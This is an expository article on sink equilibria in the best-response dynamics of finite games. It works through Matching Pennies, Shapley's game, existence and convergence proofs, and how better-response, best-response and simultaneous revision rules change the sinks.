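# Sink equilibria and absorbing sets in best-response dynamics of finite games

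## Games in which best responses never settle

In best-response dynamics, players revise their strategies one at a time, each switching to whatever pays best against the others' current strategies. The revisions stop if play reaches a combination of strategies that no player wants to leave, but in some games this never happens. A finite game has finitely many combinations, so players who never stop revising must keep returning to some of them, and play eventually enters a set of combinations that it cannot leave. *Sink Equilibria and Convergence* (Goemans, Mirrokni and Vetta, 2005) named such a set a sink equilibrium.

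The process is much older than the name. Biggar and Shames (2025), in *Preference graphs*, trace it to the economist Augustin Cournot, who in 1838 described rivals each answering the other's last choice with a best response. Researchers still study play that never settles. Karelas, Lugosi and Zhang (2026), in *Cycle structure of best-response dynamics in random bimatrix games*, study two-player games because best responses in them so often lead to endless cycles instead of a resting point.

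### Finite games and best responses

Nash (1951), in *Non-Cooperative Games*, defines a finite game by its players, their strategies and their payoffs. Each of the n players has a finite list of pure strategies, which are the actions open to that player. A profile s = (s₁, …, sₙ) consists of one pure strategy for each player, and s₋ᵢ stands for the strategies of everyone except player i. Player i's payoff function uᵢ assigns a number uᵢ(s) to every profile s. The number of profiles is the product of the numbers of strategies, so it is finite but grows quickly. Ten players with three strategies each have 59,049 profiles.

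A strategy a is a best response for player i to s₋ᵢ if no other strategy gives that player a higher payoff: uᵢ(a, s₋ᵢ) ≥ uᵢ(b, s₋ᵢ) for every strategy b of player i. A better response only has to improve on the player's current strategy sᵢ: uᵢ(a, s₋ᵢ) > uᵢ(sᵢ, s₋ᵢ). If a player's current payoff is 1 and their two other strategies would give 2 and 3, both are better responses, but only the one that gives 3 is a best response.

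A player can have several best responses to the same s₋ᵢ. Biggar and Shames call a game strict if no player is indifferent between two strategies when the others' strategies are fixed, so each player in a strict game has exactly one best response to any s₋ᵢ. Strictness is a mild assumption because an arbitrarily small change to the payoffs can break every tie. The worked examples below are all strict.

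A pure Nash equilibrium is a profile at which every player is playing a best response, so nobody can gain by changing strategy alone. Such a profile need not be good for the players, and a game may not have one.

### One player at a time

The basic process starts from any profile and, at each step, selects one of the n players uniformly at random, independently of earlier selections. That player switches to a best response to the current profile, while everyone else keeps the same strategy. If the player is already playing a best response, the profile stays the same.

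Goemans and colleagues define the process this way and let a player with several best responses choose any of them. Heinrich, Jang and colleagues (2021), in *Best-response dynamics, playing sequences, and convergence to equilibrium in random games*, also have players move in random order. They compare this with a fixed order, which can lead to a different outcome in the same game.

Players in this process do not consider how the others will react to a switch, even when the reaction is obvious. They also have no memory, so a player who has been round the same loop a hundred times responds exactly as they did the first time. They never adopt a worse strategy, whether by accident or as an experiment. Nor do they need to know each other's payoffs. Johnston, Savery and colleagues (2026), in *Game connectivity and adaptive dynamics in many-action games*, count best-response play among the "simple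 adaptive" dynamics, in which a player uses at most their own preferences and the last profile played.

Few real decision-makers are this short-sighted, and Goemans and colleagues concede that the assumption is "very restrictive and unrealistic in many situations". They adopt it because it makes the idea simpler to present, and because they see no intrinsic mathematical obstacle to applying the same methods to richer behaviour. The assumption fits best when players move repeatedly and commit to definite actions, as in their example of auctions.

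If the process reaches a pure Nash equilibrium, it stays there, because whichever player is picked at random is already playing a best response. The Prisoner's Dilemma always ends this way. Each of two players can cooperate or defect, and defecting pays more whatever the other does. Starting from mutual cooperation, the first player to get a turn defects, the other defects when their turn comes, and neither changes again. Abbadi, Laraki and Mertikopoulos (2026), in *What preferences can—and cannot—predict in multi-agent online learning*, use this game as their example of a game in which every sequence of improvements leads to the same resting point.

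### Matching Pennies, move by move

Matching Pennies is the smallest kind of game in which best responses never settle. Two players, Even and Odd, each lay down a penny showing heads (H) or tails (T). If the pennies match, Even wins Odd's penny, and if they differ, Odd wins Even's. The players usually choose at the same time and in secret, but in the best-response process both coins are visible, and at each step one player, picked at random, may turn over their own coin.

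The game has four profiles. In the table Even's coin comes first.

| Current profile | Payoff to Even | Payoff to Odd | Who gains by switching | Profile after the switch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (H, H) | +1 | −1 | Odd | (H, T) |
| (H, T) | −1 | +1 | Even | (T, T) |
| (T, T) | +1 | −1 | Odd | (T, H) |
| (T, H) | −1 | +1 | Even | (H, H) |

Suppose the coins start at (H, H) and chance picks Even first. Even is winning and leaves the coin alone. Chance then picks Odd, who is losing and switches to tails, which brings play to (H, T). If Odd is picked again, nothing changes, because Odd is now winning. When Even's turn comes, Even switches to tails, giving (T, T). Odd then switches to heads, giving (T, H), and Even switches to heads, which returns the coins to (H, H).

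The game has no pure Nash equilibrium, because at every profile exactly one player is losing, and that player can win by turning over their coin. This is the only move that either player wants to make, and it leads to the next profile in the table, so play always cycles in the same direction. The random order in which players move affects only the speed of the cycle. At each step the losing player gets the turn with probability 1/2, so play stays at each profile for two steps on average, and a full cycle takes eight steps on average.

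The players' lack of foresight matters here because when Odd turns from heads to tails at (H, H), the gain lasts only until Even's turn. If Odd looked one move ahead, Odd would know this, but so would Even, and each player can beat any coin position the other chooses.

### Why Nash's theorem does not help

Nash's theorem that every finite game has an equilibrium does not remove this difficulty, because the theorem is about mixed strategies. A mixed strategy is a probability distribution over a player's pure strategies, such as "heads with probability 0.7, tails with probability 0.3", and players evaluate mixed strategies by their expected payoff. In a mixed Nash equilibrium, no player can raise their expected payoff by changing strategy alone. Some players' strategies may put all their weight on a single action.

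Matching Pennies has exactly one such equilibrium. If Odd shows heads with probability q, Even expects 2q − 1 from showing heads and 1 − 2q from showing tails. When q is above 1/2, heads is strictly better, so Even shows heads every time. But then Odd's best response is to show tails every time, which contradicts q being above 1/2. If q is below 1/2, the same contradiction arises with heads and tails swapped. So q must be 1/2, and the same reasoning shows that Even must also show heads with probability 1/2. Each player then expects a payoff of zero.

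The best-response process cannot reach this equilibrium, because each coin always shows a definite face and play is therefore always at one of the four pure profiles. Chance determines only which player moves. That player can see the other's coin and so has no reason to toss his or her own.

Nash's proofs do not describe how players could reach an equilibrium either. In *Equilibrium Points in n-Person Games*, Nash (1950) says that one combination of strategies counters another if each player's strategy in the first is a best response to the other players' strategies in the second. An equilibrium is a combination that counters itself, and a fixed-point theorem from topology guarantees that one exists. The 1951 proof uses an explicit adjustment rule. For each of a player's pure strategies, the rule takes the amount by which that strategy would beat the player's current expected payoff, or zero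 if it would not. It adds these amounts to the weights in the player's current mixed strategy and rescales the weights to sum to one. The combinations that the rule leaves unchanged are exactly the equilibria, and because the rule is continuous, Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees at least one.

This rule resembles a learning process, but it differs from best-response play at the first step. At (H, H), Odd would gain 2 by switching to tails. The weights on Odd's heads and tails therefore go from 1 and 0 to 1 and 2, and after rescaling Odd shows heads with probability 1/3 and tails with probability 2/3. Under best-response play, Odd would switch to tails with certainty. Brouwer's theorem guarantees only that a fixed point exists, not that applying the rule repeatedly leads to one.

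Goemans and colleagues also object to mixed equilibria on practical grounds, arguing that in many games it is unrealistic to suppose that players randomise. Whether they are right depends on the game, but in either case a mixed equilibrium is mismatched with a process that moves only among pure profiles.

### The process as a graph and as a Markov chain

A directed graph is a set of nodes with arrows between some of them. The best-response graph of a game has the profiles as its nodes, and it has an arrow from one profile to another whenever a single player can make that change by switching to a best response. The better-response graph has an arrow for every improving switch, whether or not the switch is the best available. Matching Pennies gives the same picture either way, because each player has only one alternative to the current strategy:

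(H, H) → (H, T) → (T, T) → (T, H) → (H, H)

A path is a sequence of profiles that follows the arrows, and a path that returns to its starting point is a cycle. A strongly connected component is a maximal set of profiles in which a path leads from each profile to every other. In Matching Pennies, all four profiles lie on one cycle, so they form a single component.

Adding a third strategy for Odd creates profiles that play can leave but never return to. Suppose Odd can also keep the penny in a pocket (P) and pay Even a forfeit of two pennies if Even shows heads and three if Even shows tails. Odd would never choose P, because showing either face loses at most one penny, but play might start there. From (H, P), one arrow leads to (H, T), where Odd shows tails instead, and another leads to (T, P), where Even switches to tails to collect the larger forfeit. The only arrow from (T, P) leads to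 (T, H). No arrow leads from the four original profiles back to (H, P) or (T, P), so each of these two is a component of one profile. The better-response graph now also differs from the best-response graph. For example, it has an additional arrow from (H, P) to (H, H), because showing heads would cut Odd's loss from two pennies to one.

The graph shows which moves are possible, and a finite Markov chain adds how likely each one is. The chain consists of a finite set of states and, for each ordered pair of states, a transition probability, which is the chance of moving from the first to the second in one step. This chance depends only on the present state, so the model suits players without memory. In a strict game with n players, the basic process moves along each best-response arrow with probability 1/n and stays put with probability k/n, where k is the number of players already playing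 a best response. At a pure Nash equilibrium, k = n, so the process stays put with certainty. In Matching Pennies, n = 2 and k = 1 at all four profiles, so the process stays put or moves with probability 1/2 each.

A state is recurrent if the chain, started there, is certain to return, and transient otherwise. The four original profiles are recurrent. The profiles (H, P) and (T, P) are transient because Odd takes the coin out of the pocket on their first turn and never puts it back. The probability that Odd has not had a turn after t steps is (1/2)ᵗ, which is below one in a thousand by the tenth step.

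Recurrent states are grouped into recurrent communication classes. *Learning with Episodic Hypothesis Testing in General Games* (2025) defines such a class as a set of states that the chain never leaves once it enters, and within which it can get from any state to any other. The four profiles in which both coins are on the table form one such class. Any pure Nash equilibrium of a strict game also forms a class, with a single member.

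Matching Pennies is unusually simple because it has only one such class and no pure equilibrium. Heinrich and colleagues point out that a game can contain both a pure equilibrium and a set of other profiles that best responses never leave. Changing the rule players follow does not remove this difficulty in general. Johnston and colleagues cite a result by Sergiu Hart and Andreu Mas-Colell that, for every simple adaptive dynamic, some game has a pure equilibrium but play is not guaranteed to reach any.

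Best-response play in a finite game of any size raises three questions. The first is which sets of profiles play can end up in, and whether at least one such set always exists. The second is which set play reaches from a given starting profile when there are several, and how much this depends on who moves first. The third is how often each profile occurs once play is inside a set, and how well the players do there.

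## What a sink equilibrium is and why every game has one

Goemans and colleagues define a sink equilibrium, or sink for short, as a strongly connected component of the best-response graph that no arrow leaves. Play that enters a sink stays there, and it can reach every profile in the sink from any other.

A sink equilibrium must be a strongly connected component and have no arrows leaving it, and neither condition is enough alone. The set of all profiles in a game has no arrows leaving it, but it may include profiles that play can never return to after leaving, such as (H, P) in the version of Matching Pennies where Odd can pocket the coin. The profile (H, P) is a strongly connected component by itself, but arrows lead out of it.

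A non-empty set of profiles is closed if no arrow leaves it. The sinks are exactly the closed sets that contain no smaller closed set. For any profile in a closed set, the profiles that play can reach from it, together with the profile itself, form a closed set inside the original one. In a sink, this reachable set is always the whole sink, so the sink contains no smaller closed set. Conversely, if a closed set contains no smaller one, the reachable set from each of its profiles must be the whole set, so the set is strongly connected. Game theorists had used closed sets before 2005, but the best known, CURB sets, consist of strategies for each player rather than individual profiles.

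The word "equilibrium" applies to the whole set rather than to each profile in it, because in a sink with several profiles, at least one player still has a move to make at every profile.

Goemans and colleagues define sink equilibria for any rule of play, with an arrow for each move that has positive probability, and then focus on best responses. Biggar and Shames use the term for the sinks of the better-response graph. The existence and convergence proofs below require only that the graph be finite, so they hold for both definitions.

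### Existence

Every finite game has at least one sink. To prove this, Goemans and colleagues shrink each strongly connected component to a single node and keep only the arrows between different components. The smaller graph has no cycles. If a path led from component A to component B and another led back, every profile in A could reach every profile in B and vice versa, so A and B would be one component. A walk that starts at any node of the smaller graph and follows the arrows therefore never visits a node twice. Since there are finitely many nodes, the walk must stop at one with no outgoing arrow, which is a sink.

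In the pocket version of Matching Pennies, the smaller graph has three nodes: (H, P), (T, P), and the cycle of four profiles in which both coins are on the table. Only the cycle has no arrow leading out of it, so it is the only sink.

The proof also shows that a path leads from every profile to some sink. The walk can start at any component, and inside each component that isn't a sink, play can get from the profile where it enters to one where it can leave.

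A game that is not finite may have no sink. Suppose two players each name a whole number and the higher number wins. A player who is behind or tied can win by naming any number above the other's, and each such move raises the higher of the two numbers. Play therefore never stops and never returns to an earlier profile, so the game has no sink.

Nash needed mixed strategies and a fixed-point theorem to guarantee an equilibrium. Biggar and Shames point out that sinks exist because the solution may be a set of pure profiles. That makes the guarantee weak in some games. In ordinary Matching Pennies, for example, the sink contains all four profiles, so it doesn't rule any out.

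### Sinks and recurrent classes

The exact probabilities of the moves do not affect which profiles recur, as long as every arrow has positive probability and the process makes no other moves, except that it may stay where it is. The recurrent classes of every such Markov chain are exactly the sinks, and the chain enters one of them with probability 1. This covers the basic process, as well as a process that gives one player ninety-nine turns in a hundred, provided every other player sometimes gets one.

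To prove this, let M be the number of profiles and p the smallest probability that the chain gives to any arrow. From a profile outside the sinks, some path leads to a sink, and without loops it has at most M − 1 arrows. The chain follows this path with probability at least p^(M−1), and once inside the sink it stays. The chance of still being outside every sink after M − 1 steps is therefore at most 1 − p^(M−1). The same bound applies to the next M − 1 steps, wherever the chain then stands, and to every later block. After k blocks the chance of still being outside is at most

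(1 − p^(M−1))^k,

which shrinks geometrically to zero as k grows.

A profile outside the sinks is transient, because the chain may follow a loop-free path from it into a sink and never return. Inside a sink, a path of at most M − 1 arrows leads from each profile to any other, and the chain cannot leave the sink. By the same block argument, the chain is certain to reach any given profile in the sink and to return to it after each visit. Every profile in the sink is therefore recurrent, and together they form one recurrent class.

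The bound proves convergence but estimates its speed poorly. The pocket game has six profiles and p is 1/2, so the bound shows only that the chance of play still being outside the sink after five steps is at most 31/32. Starting from (T, P), the true chance is 1/32, because play enters the sink on Odd's first turn. In some large games, though, play does take a very long time to reach a sink.

Mirrokni and Skopalik (2009), in *On the Complexity of Nash Dynamics and Sink equilibria*, describe the profiles in sinks as those that a long enough random sequence of best responses has a non-zero probability of reaching. This is true only in the limit, because play that starts at (T, P) has a positive chance of still being there after any number of steps. Abbadi and colleagues give the limiting version for better responses, which is that any probability distribution over profiles that the process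 leaves unchanged puts all its weight on sinks.

### Pure equilibria and ties

A pure Nash equilibrium of a strict game is a one-profile sink, because no player has another best response to switch to. Conversely, every one-profile sink is a pure Nash equilibrium, because otherwise some player could gain by switching to a best response, and that switch would be an arrow out of the sink.

In games with ties, the condition must apply to the equilibrium itself. A pure equilibrium is strict if each player would get a lower payoff by switching alone. In the following game, the first number in each cell is the row player's payoff.

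| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Top | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Bottom | 1, 0 | 2, 2 |

Neither player can gain by leaving (Top, Left), so it is a pure equilibrium. But Bottom is just as good as Top against Left, so the row player can switch to it if players may choose any best response. The column player then gains by switching to Right, and play stops at (Bottom, Right), a strict equilibrium. This is the only sink, so (Top, Left) is not in one. *Swim till You Sink* (2024) includes another game with a pure equilibrium that belongs to no sink.

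Whether this can happen depends on which moves the graph includes. Milchtaich (2026), in *Potentials and Weak Potentials in Acyclic and Weakly Acyclic Games*, distinguishes a best-reply graph, which includes moves between equally good best responses, from a best-improvement graph, which includes only moves that raise the mover's payoff. Every pure equilibrium is a sink of the best-improvement graph, but only strict equilibria are sinks of the best-reply graph. In a strict game, the two graphs are the same.

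### Games in which every sink is an equilibrium

A potential game is one whose better-response graph has no cycles. A sequence of improvements in such a game can never return to a profile, so it must stop, and it can stop only at a pure equilibrium. The game may have several pure equilibria. For example, if two players each choose A or B and both win a prize when their choices match, then (A, A) and (B, B) are both sinks.

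The name refers to a function P, called a potential, that assigns a number to each profile and increases with every better response by any player. A game with a potential cannot have a cycle, because P would increase at every step and yet have to return to its starting value. Milchtaich also proves the converse. If the graph has no cycles, P(s) can be defined as minus the length of the longest path that starts at s. When there is a move from s to t, the longest path from s is at least one step longer than the longest path from t, so P(t) is at least P(s) + 1.

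When all players receive the same payoff, that payoff is a potential. Congestion games, in which the cost of a road or other resource depends on how many players use it, also have a potential. Biggar and Shames use "potential game" only for games in which the change in P is proportional to the mover's gain. They call strict games without better-response cycles "ordinal potential games".

A strict game is weakly acyclic if every sink of its best-response graph is a single profile. Equivalently, from every profile at least one best-response path leads to a pure equilibrium. If all sinks are single profiles, such a path exists because every profile has a path to some sink. If some sink has several profiles, it contains no pure equilibrium, and play inside it can never reach one. By the convergence result above, best responses in random order reach a pure equilibrium from every starting profile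 with probability 1 exactly when the game is weakly acyclic. The graph of a weakly acyclic game can still have cycles, provided that a best-response path leads from each cycle to a pure equilibrium.

Milchtaich defines a weak potential for these games as minus the number of moves from a profile to the nearest equilibrium. At any non-equilibrium profile, at least one move increases this potential, but others may not.

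The difference appears in games where players move in turn and see all earlier moves. In a game with the structure of Milchtaich's counterexample, Player 1 opens a left or a right door, and Player 2, who sees which, either shares the prize behind it or keeps it. Player 2 always earns more by keeping the prize. Player 1 prefers a door where Player 2 shares to one where Player 2 keeps the prize, and prefers the left door if Player 2 treats both alike. A strategy for Player 2 specifies what to do at each door.

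Suppose Player 1 opens the left door, and Player 2 plans to keep the prize on the left but share it on the right. Player 1's best response is to switch to the right door. Player 2 then gains by keeping the prize on the right, and can also switch to sharing on the left, because the plan for the left door doesn't affect Player 2's payoff while that door stays closed. Player 1 returns to the left door, Player 2 swaps the two choices back, and the cycle repeats.

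Player 2 can leave the cycle by choosing to keep the prize behind both doors, which is an equally good best response. Player 1 then opens the left door, and neither player can gain by changing. Milchtaich reports a theorem by Nikolai Kukushkin that every finite game of this sequential kind has such a path to an equilibrium from every profile. The theorem covers only moves that raise the mover's payoff. If Player 2 may also switch between equally good plans, play can leave the equilibrium, because Player 2 can start promising to share on the right without lowering their payoff, and the cycle begins again.

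### Shapley's game

A game slightly larger than Matching Pennies has a sink that leaves out some profiles and contains no pure equilibrium. Lloyd Shapley introduced it in *Some Topics in Two-Person Games* (1964). One version is Rock-Paper-Scissors with a penalty for ties, where the winner gets 1, the loser gets 0, and each player gets −1 if they tie.

| Row's choice | Column: Rock | Column: Scissors | Column: Paper |
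|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | −1, −1 | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |
| Scissors | 0, 1 | −1, −1 | 1, 0 |
| Paper | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | −1, −1 |

Suppose Row shows rock and Column shows scissors. Row is winning and has no reason to move. Column's best response to rock is paper, which makes Column the winner, and Row then switches to scissors. The loser always switches to whatever beats the winner's current choice, and the roles reverse. Play goes round six profiles, with Row's choice written first:

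(Rock, Scissors) → (Rock, Paper) → (Scissors, Paper) → (Scissors, Rock) → (Paper, Rock) → (Paper, Scissors) → (Rock, Scissors)

No other arrow leaves any of these profiles, so the cycle is a sink. The three ties, on the diagonal of the table, are transient. At a tie both players want to move, so play enters the cycle on the first step, whoever gets the turn. From (Rock, Rock), for example, it goes to (Paper, Rock) if Row moves and to (Rock, Paper) if Column does. Play never returns to a tie, because a tie is a player's worst outcome against any choice by the other player.

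The better-response graph has the same sink. It has extra arrows from the ties, because losing is better than tying, but no extra arrows from the cycle, because the loser there can improve in only one way.

Shapley required only that each player rank the three replies to each of the other's strategies in a certain order, and any payoffs with that order give the same graph. He was studying fictitious play, a learning rule in which each player responds to all of the other's past choices, not just the latest one. According to Shapley, such a counterexample needs elements of both coordination and competition. In this version, both players want to avoid ties but compete over who wins.

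In the game's only Nash equilibrium, both players choose each option with probability 1/3, so they tie a third of the time. Biggar and Shames conclude that the sink gives a sharper prediction here because it excludes ties. But in Matching Pennies the sink includes every profile, while the mixed equilibrium at least gives each one a probability.

### Two players: every sink is an equilibrium or a simple cycle

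In every two-player game with unique best responses, each sink of the best-response graph is either a single pure equilibrium or a simple cycle, meaning a cycle that visits no profile twice. The length of the cycle is even and at least four. Matching Pennies and Shapley's game both have a sink that is a simple cycle.

The proof uses the fact that a player who has just moved is already playing a best response. In a sink with more than one profile, each profile has an arrow leading into it from inside the sink, because the sink is strongly connected. If that arrow is a move by Row, then Row is playing the only best response to Column's strategy, so any arrow out must be a move by Column. Column must have such a move, because otherwise the profile would be a pure equilibrium and so a sink by itself. Column also has only one best response, so exactly one arrow leaves the profile. The same reasoning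 applies if the arrow in is a move by Column.

From any profile in the sink, play therefore has only one possible route, which visits every other profile in the sink before returning to the start, so the sink is a simple cycle. Row and Column alternate moves around it, so its length is even. The length cannot be two, because after each player has moved once, both strategies have changed.

We can also find the sinks without drawing the profile graph. For each strategy r of Row, let f(r) be Row's best response to Column's best response to r. If we start from any r and keep applying f, we must eventually repeat a strategy, because Row has finitely many.

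If f(r) = r, then r and Column's best response to it form a pure equilibrium. If f instead moves through k different strategies in a loop, with k at least two, then those strategies and Column's k best responses to them produce a sink of 2k profiles, because each application of f covers one move by Column and one by Row. Conversely, every sink gives a loop of f, because Row's strategies in the sink follow one another in the order given by f.

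In Shapley's game, Column's best response to rock is paper, and Row's best response to paper is scissors, so f takes rock to scissors. Likewise, it takes scissors to paper and paper to rock, so the loop has three strategies and the sink has six profiles. In Matching Pennies, f swaps Even's heads and tails, which gives a loop of two strategies and a sink of four profiles.

Karelas and colleagues use an equivalent graph with one node for each strategy of each player and an arrow from each strategy to the other player's best response. Exactly one arrow leaves each node, so paths that meet stay together, and different cycles never share a node. Different sinks of such a game therefore have no strategy in common, which limits how many profiles can recur. If each player has 100 strategies, the game has 10,000 profiles, but its sinks together contain at most 200 of them.

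Authors measure the length of these cycles differently. Karelas and colleagues count the nodes, so Shapley's game has a cycle of length six and a pure equilibrium is a cycle of length two. *Best reply structure and equilibrium convergence in generic games* (2017) counts each player's moves, so Shapley's cycle is a "best reply 3-cycle" and a pure equilibrium is a fixed point.

The theorem also simplifies the classes of games defined above. In a two-player game with unique best responses, any cycle in the best-response graph is a sink, because only one arrow leaves each profile in the cycle. Play therefore cannot leave a cycle, so such a game is weakly acyclic only if its best-response graph has no cycles. This result does not apply to the game with two doors, because Player 2 has several best responses there.

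For games with unique best responses, the theorem also gives a short proof of a result that Biggar and Shames credit to Satoru Takahashi and Tetsuo Yamamori. Restricting each player to some of their strategies gives a subgame. If every subgame of a two-player game has a pure equilibrium, the game is weakly acyclic. If it were not, it would have a sink of 2k profiles, with k at least two. Restricting both players to the strategies in that sink keeps all their best responses to one another, so f still moves every one of Row's strategies to a different one, and the subgame has no pure equilibrium. The result fails with more than two players, although Milchtaich cites a theorem that such a game is weakly acyclic if every subgame has exactly one pure equilibrium.

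Both assumptions about responses are necessary. If Odd in Matching Pennies can show heads on either of two identical coins, Odd has two best responses to tails, and the sink branches there. Under better responses, a player who has just moved may not have reached a best response and may want to move again.

### Three or more players

With three players, the one who has just moved has no reason to move again, but both of the others may want to move. Suppose a third player joins Matching Pennies and wins a prize whenever their coin matches Even's, while the payoffs to Even and Odd stay the same. If Even and Odd both show tails and the third player shows heads, Odd wants to switch to heads and the third player wants to switch to tails, so two arrows leave the profile.

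All eight profiles of this game form a single sink, because play can get from any profile to any other. Even and Odd first go round their usual cycle until Even shows the face that the onlooker shows in the target profile. The onlooker then takes a turn, after which only Even and Odd move until their coins also match the target. One arrow leaves each of the four profiles where the onlooker matches Even, and two leave each of the other four, so chance now affects the route that play takes through the sink as well as its speed.

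A cycle in a three-player game may also fail to be a sink. Suppose a referee, who can declare the game open or closed, replaces the onlooker. When the game is open, Even and Odd have their usual payoffs. When it is closed, each does better showing heads, whatever the other does. The referee prefers the game closed if both coins show heads and open otherwise.

The four open profiles form the familiar cycle, but whenever both coins show heads, the referee may get a turn before Odd and close the game. No player then wants to change strategy. Play can also reach this profile from every other profile, so it is the only sink. The game is weakly acyclic and has no ties, but its best-response graph still contains a cycle.

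Some three-player games have a simple cycle as their sink. In a game due to James Jordan, each player shows heads or tails. Player 1 wants to match Player 2, Player 2 wants to match Player 3, and Player 3 wants to differ from Player 1. Starting from three heads, only Player 3 wants to move, then only Player 2, then only Player 1, which brings play to three tails. Three more moves in the same order lead back to three heads. At the two remaining profiles, heads-tails-heads and tails-heads-tails, all three players want to move, and any move leads into the cycle of six profiles.

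Biggar and Papadimitriou (2026), in *Computing stable limit cycles of learning in games*, give a condition that works for any number of players. If exactly one arrow of the better-response graph leaves each profile on a closed route, the route must be a simple cycle, because play that returned to a profile could only repeat itself. Each move must also be a best response, since a player with a still better strategy would have a second way to improve. Such a cycle is therefore a sink of both the better-response and best-response graphs. In two-player games with unique best responses, every best-response sink without a pure equilibrium satisfies the one-exit condition, but with three players it depends on the payoffs.

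## How the rule for revising changes the sinks

The sinks of a game depend on the rule for revising as well as on the payoffs. The nodes of the graph are the profiles, but the arrows depend on who may move and which strategies the mover may pick, so changing the rule can change the sinks. Goemans and colleagues call the sinks of the best-response graph "myopic" sink equilibria, but omit "myopic" when the context is clear.

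If a wide rule allows every move that a narrow rule allows, then every sink under the wide rule contains at least one sink under the narrow rule. Many comparisons between rules follow from this fact. To prove it, let S be a sink under the wide rule. No move leaves S under that rule, so none leaves it under the narrow rule either. The profiles in S and the narrow rule's arrows between them form a finite graph, which has a sink by the existence proof above. Since no arrow leads out of S, this is also a sink of the whole game under the narrow rule.

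Different sinks under the wide rule share no profiles, so the narrow rule has at least as many sinks as the wide one. Allowing more moves can enlarge sinks, merge them or let play leave them.

### Best responses or better responses

If players move only when they gain, every best-response move is also a better-response move, so every better-response sink contains a best-response sink. Pure equilibria are sinks under both rules, so the rules can differ only in their sinks with several profiles. In the following game, play can cycle forever under one rule but not the other.

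| | L | C | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| T | 3, 0 | 0, 3 | 0, 1 |
| M | 0, 3 | 3, 0 | 0, 1 |
| B | −1, 0 | −1, 0 | 2, 2 |

The upper-left block works like Matching Pennies. At (T, L) Column gets 0 and the best response is C, which pays 3. Row then switches to M, Column to L, and Row back to T:

(T, L) → (T, C) → (M, C) → (M, L) → (T, L)

No other best-response arrow starts at any of these four profiles, so they form a sink. The pure equilibrium (B, R) is a second sink. Play from the other four profiles can reach either sink, depending on who moves first.

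Under better responses, Column can also switch to R at (T, L), since this raises its payoff from 0 to 1. If Column does, Row gains by switching from T to B, and play reaches (B, R) and stops. Column can leave the cycle in the same way at (M, C). The four-profile cycle is therefore no longer a sink, and (B, R) is the only sink.

Column may return to the cycle before Row gets a turn, so the first attempt to exit can fail. Suppose that each player gets the turn with probability 1/2 and chooses at random among their better responses. When Column moves from (T, L) or (M, C), Column chooses R half the time, and Row then moves before Column half the time. Each visit to one of these two profiles therefore leads to the equilibrium with probability 1/4. Starting from (T, L), play reaches the equilibrium in 16 steps on average.

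Without row B, R would no longer lead anywhere new, but Column could still move from (T, L) to (T, R) and then to (T, C). The better-response sink would therefore contain all six remaining profiles, while the best-response sink would still contain only four.

Weak acyclicity also depends on the rule. Johnston and colleagues note that every game that is weakly acyclic under best responses is also weakly acyclic under better responses. This is because every better-response sink contains a best-response sink. If that best-response sink is a pure equilibrium, no move leaves it, so it must be the whole better-response sink. The converse fails in the 3×3 game, where better responses always lead to an equilibrium but best responses may not.

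Best responses can be worse than better responses at finding an equilibrium, even though an equilibrium consists of best responses. Amiet, Collevecchio and Hamza (2020), in *When "Better" is better than "Best"*, proved this for large two-player games with independent random payoffs. When such a game has a pure equilibrium, better responses almost always reach one, whereas best responses almost always get stuck in a cycle.

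Their proof shows that a small better-response sink needs an unlikely arrangement of payoffs. If the sink contains v profiles from one row, Column must prefer those v profiles to all others in the row, because otherwise Column could improve by leaving the sink. A best-response cycle needs only one particular profile in each of its rows to be Column's favourite. In a row of 100 random payoffs, a given profile is Column's favourite with probability 1/100, but two given profiles are the top two with probability only 1/4,950. Row T of the 3×3 game fails the better-response condition because the cycle's profiles give Column 0 and 3, while R gives 1, so Column can improve on 0 by leaving the cycle.

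A large better-response sink is unlikely for another reason. A sink with several profiles cannot include any profile in the same row or column as a pure equilibrium, because a single improving move would lead to the equilibrium. At every profile in the sink, Row must therefore prefer the current row to the equilibrium's row, and Column must prefer the current column to the equilibrium's. A large sink requires many of these preferences to hold at once, which is very improbable when the payoffs are independent.

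The choice of rule also affects how well players must do in a sink. *Quality of Non-Convergent Best Response Processes in Multi-Agent Systems through Sink Equilibrium* (Konda, Chandan and Marden, 2024) compares play in a sink with the profile that is best for the group. Starting from any profile in a better-response sink, players can switch to their part in that best profile, one at a time, whenever they would gain by it. Each switch is a better response, so play stays in the sink. Each player switches at most once, so the process ends at a profile where nobody would gain by switching to their part in the best profile.

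For smooth games, in which a condition relates players' gains from such switches to total welfare, Konda and colleagues derive a minimum level of welfare at that profile. The argument fails for best responses, because playing one's part may improve one's payoff without being a best response. They construct smooth 3×3 games in which the best profile has welfare 1 but every profile in the only best-response sink has welfare 0. The guarantee for better responses covers only one profile in the sink, and players may spend most of their time at others.

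### One player at a time or everyone at once

In the coordination game described earlier, two players win a prize if both choose A or both choose B. When one player moves at a time, play that starts at (A, B) stops after one step, because whoever moves first creates a match. If both players respond to the current profile at once, Row switches to B and Column switches to A, each trying to match the other. They arrive at (B, A), and the next round takes them back to (A, B).

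The simultaneous process therefore has three sinks: the equilibria (A, A) and (B, B), and the pair {(A, B), (B, A)}. This is consistent with the fact about wide and narrow rules, because the simultaneous rule replaces the single-player moves rather than adding to them. It also shows that a potential guarantees convergence only when players move one at a time. The shared payoff is a potential for this game. From either profile in the pair, a switch by one player alone would raise it from 0 to 1, but it stays at 0 when both switch.

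Letting both players revise at once makes almost no difference in Matching Pennies, because only one player wants to move at each profile. Play follows the usual cycle without any waiting. In Shapley's game, however, it creates a second sink made up of the three ties. When players move one at a time, they leave the ties immediately and never return. But if both show rock and respond at once, both switch to paper, then to scissors, then back to rock, and they get their worst payoff forever.

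Under simultaneous play in any two-player game with unique best responses, Row's next choice depends only on Column's current one, which depended only on Row's choice one round earlier. Play therefore consists of two separate alternating sequences of best responses, one starting from Row's initial strategy and the other from Column's. In the coordination game, Row's initial A leads to the equilibrium (A, A), and Column's initial B leads to (B, B). In every round, one player's strategy comes from the first sequence and the other's from the second, so the players never match.

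In a two-player potential game without ties, each of the two sequences ends at a pure equilibrium. If both end at the same one, simultaneous play settles there. If they end at different equilibria, (a, b′) and (a′, b), play alternates forever between (a, b) and (a′, b′). *Simultaneous Best-Response Dynamics in Random Potential Games* (Ashkenazi-Golan, Mergoni Cecchelli and Plumb, 2025) proves that longer cycles cannot occur in these games, and that the two-step cycle is the typical outcome when payoffs are random and each player has many strategies. But in the paper's simulations with three or more players, simultaneous best responses usually reached an equilibrium.

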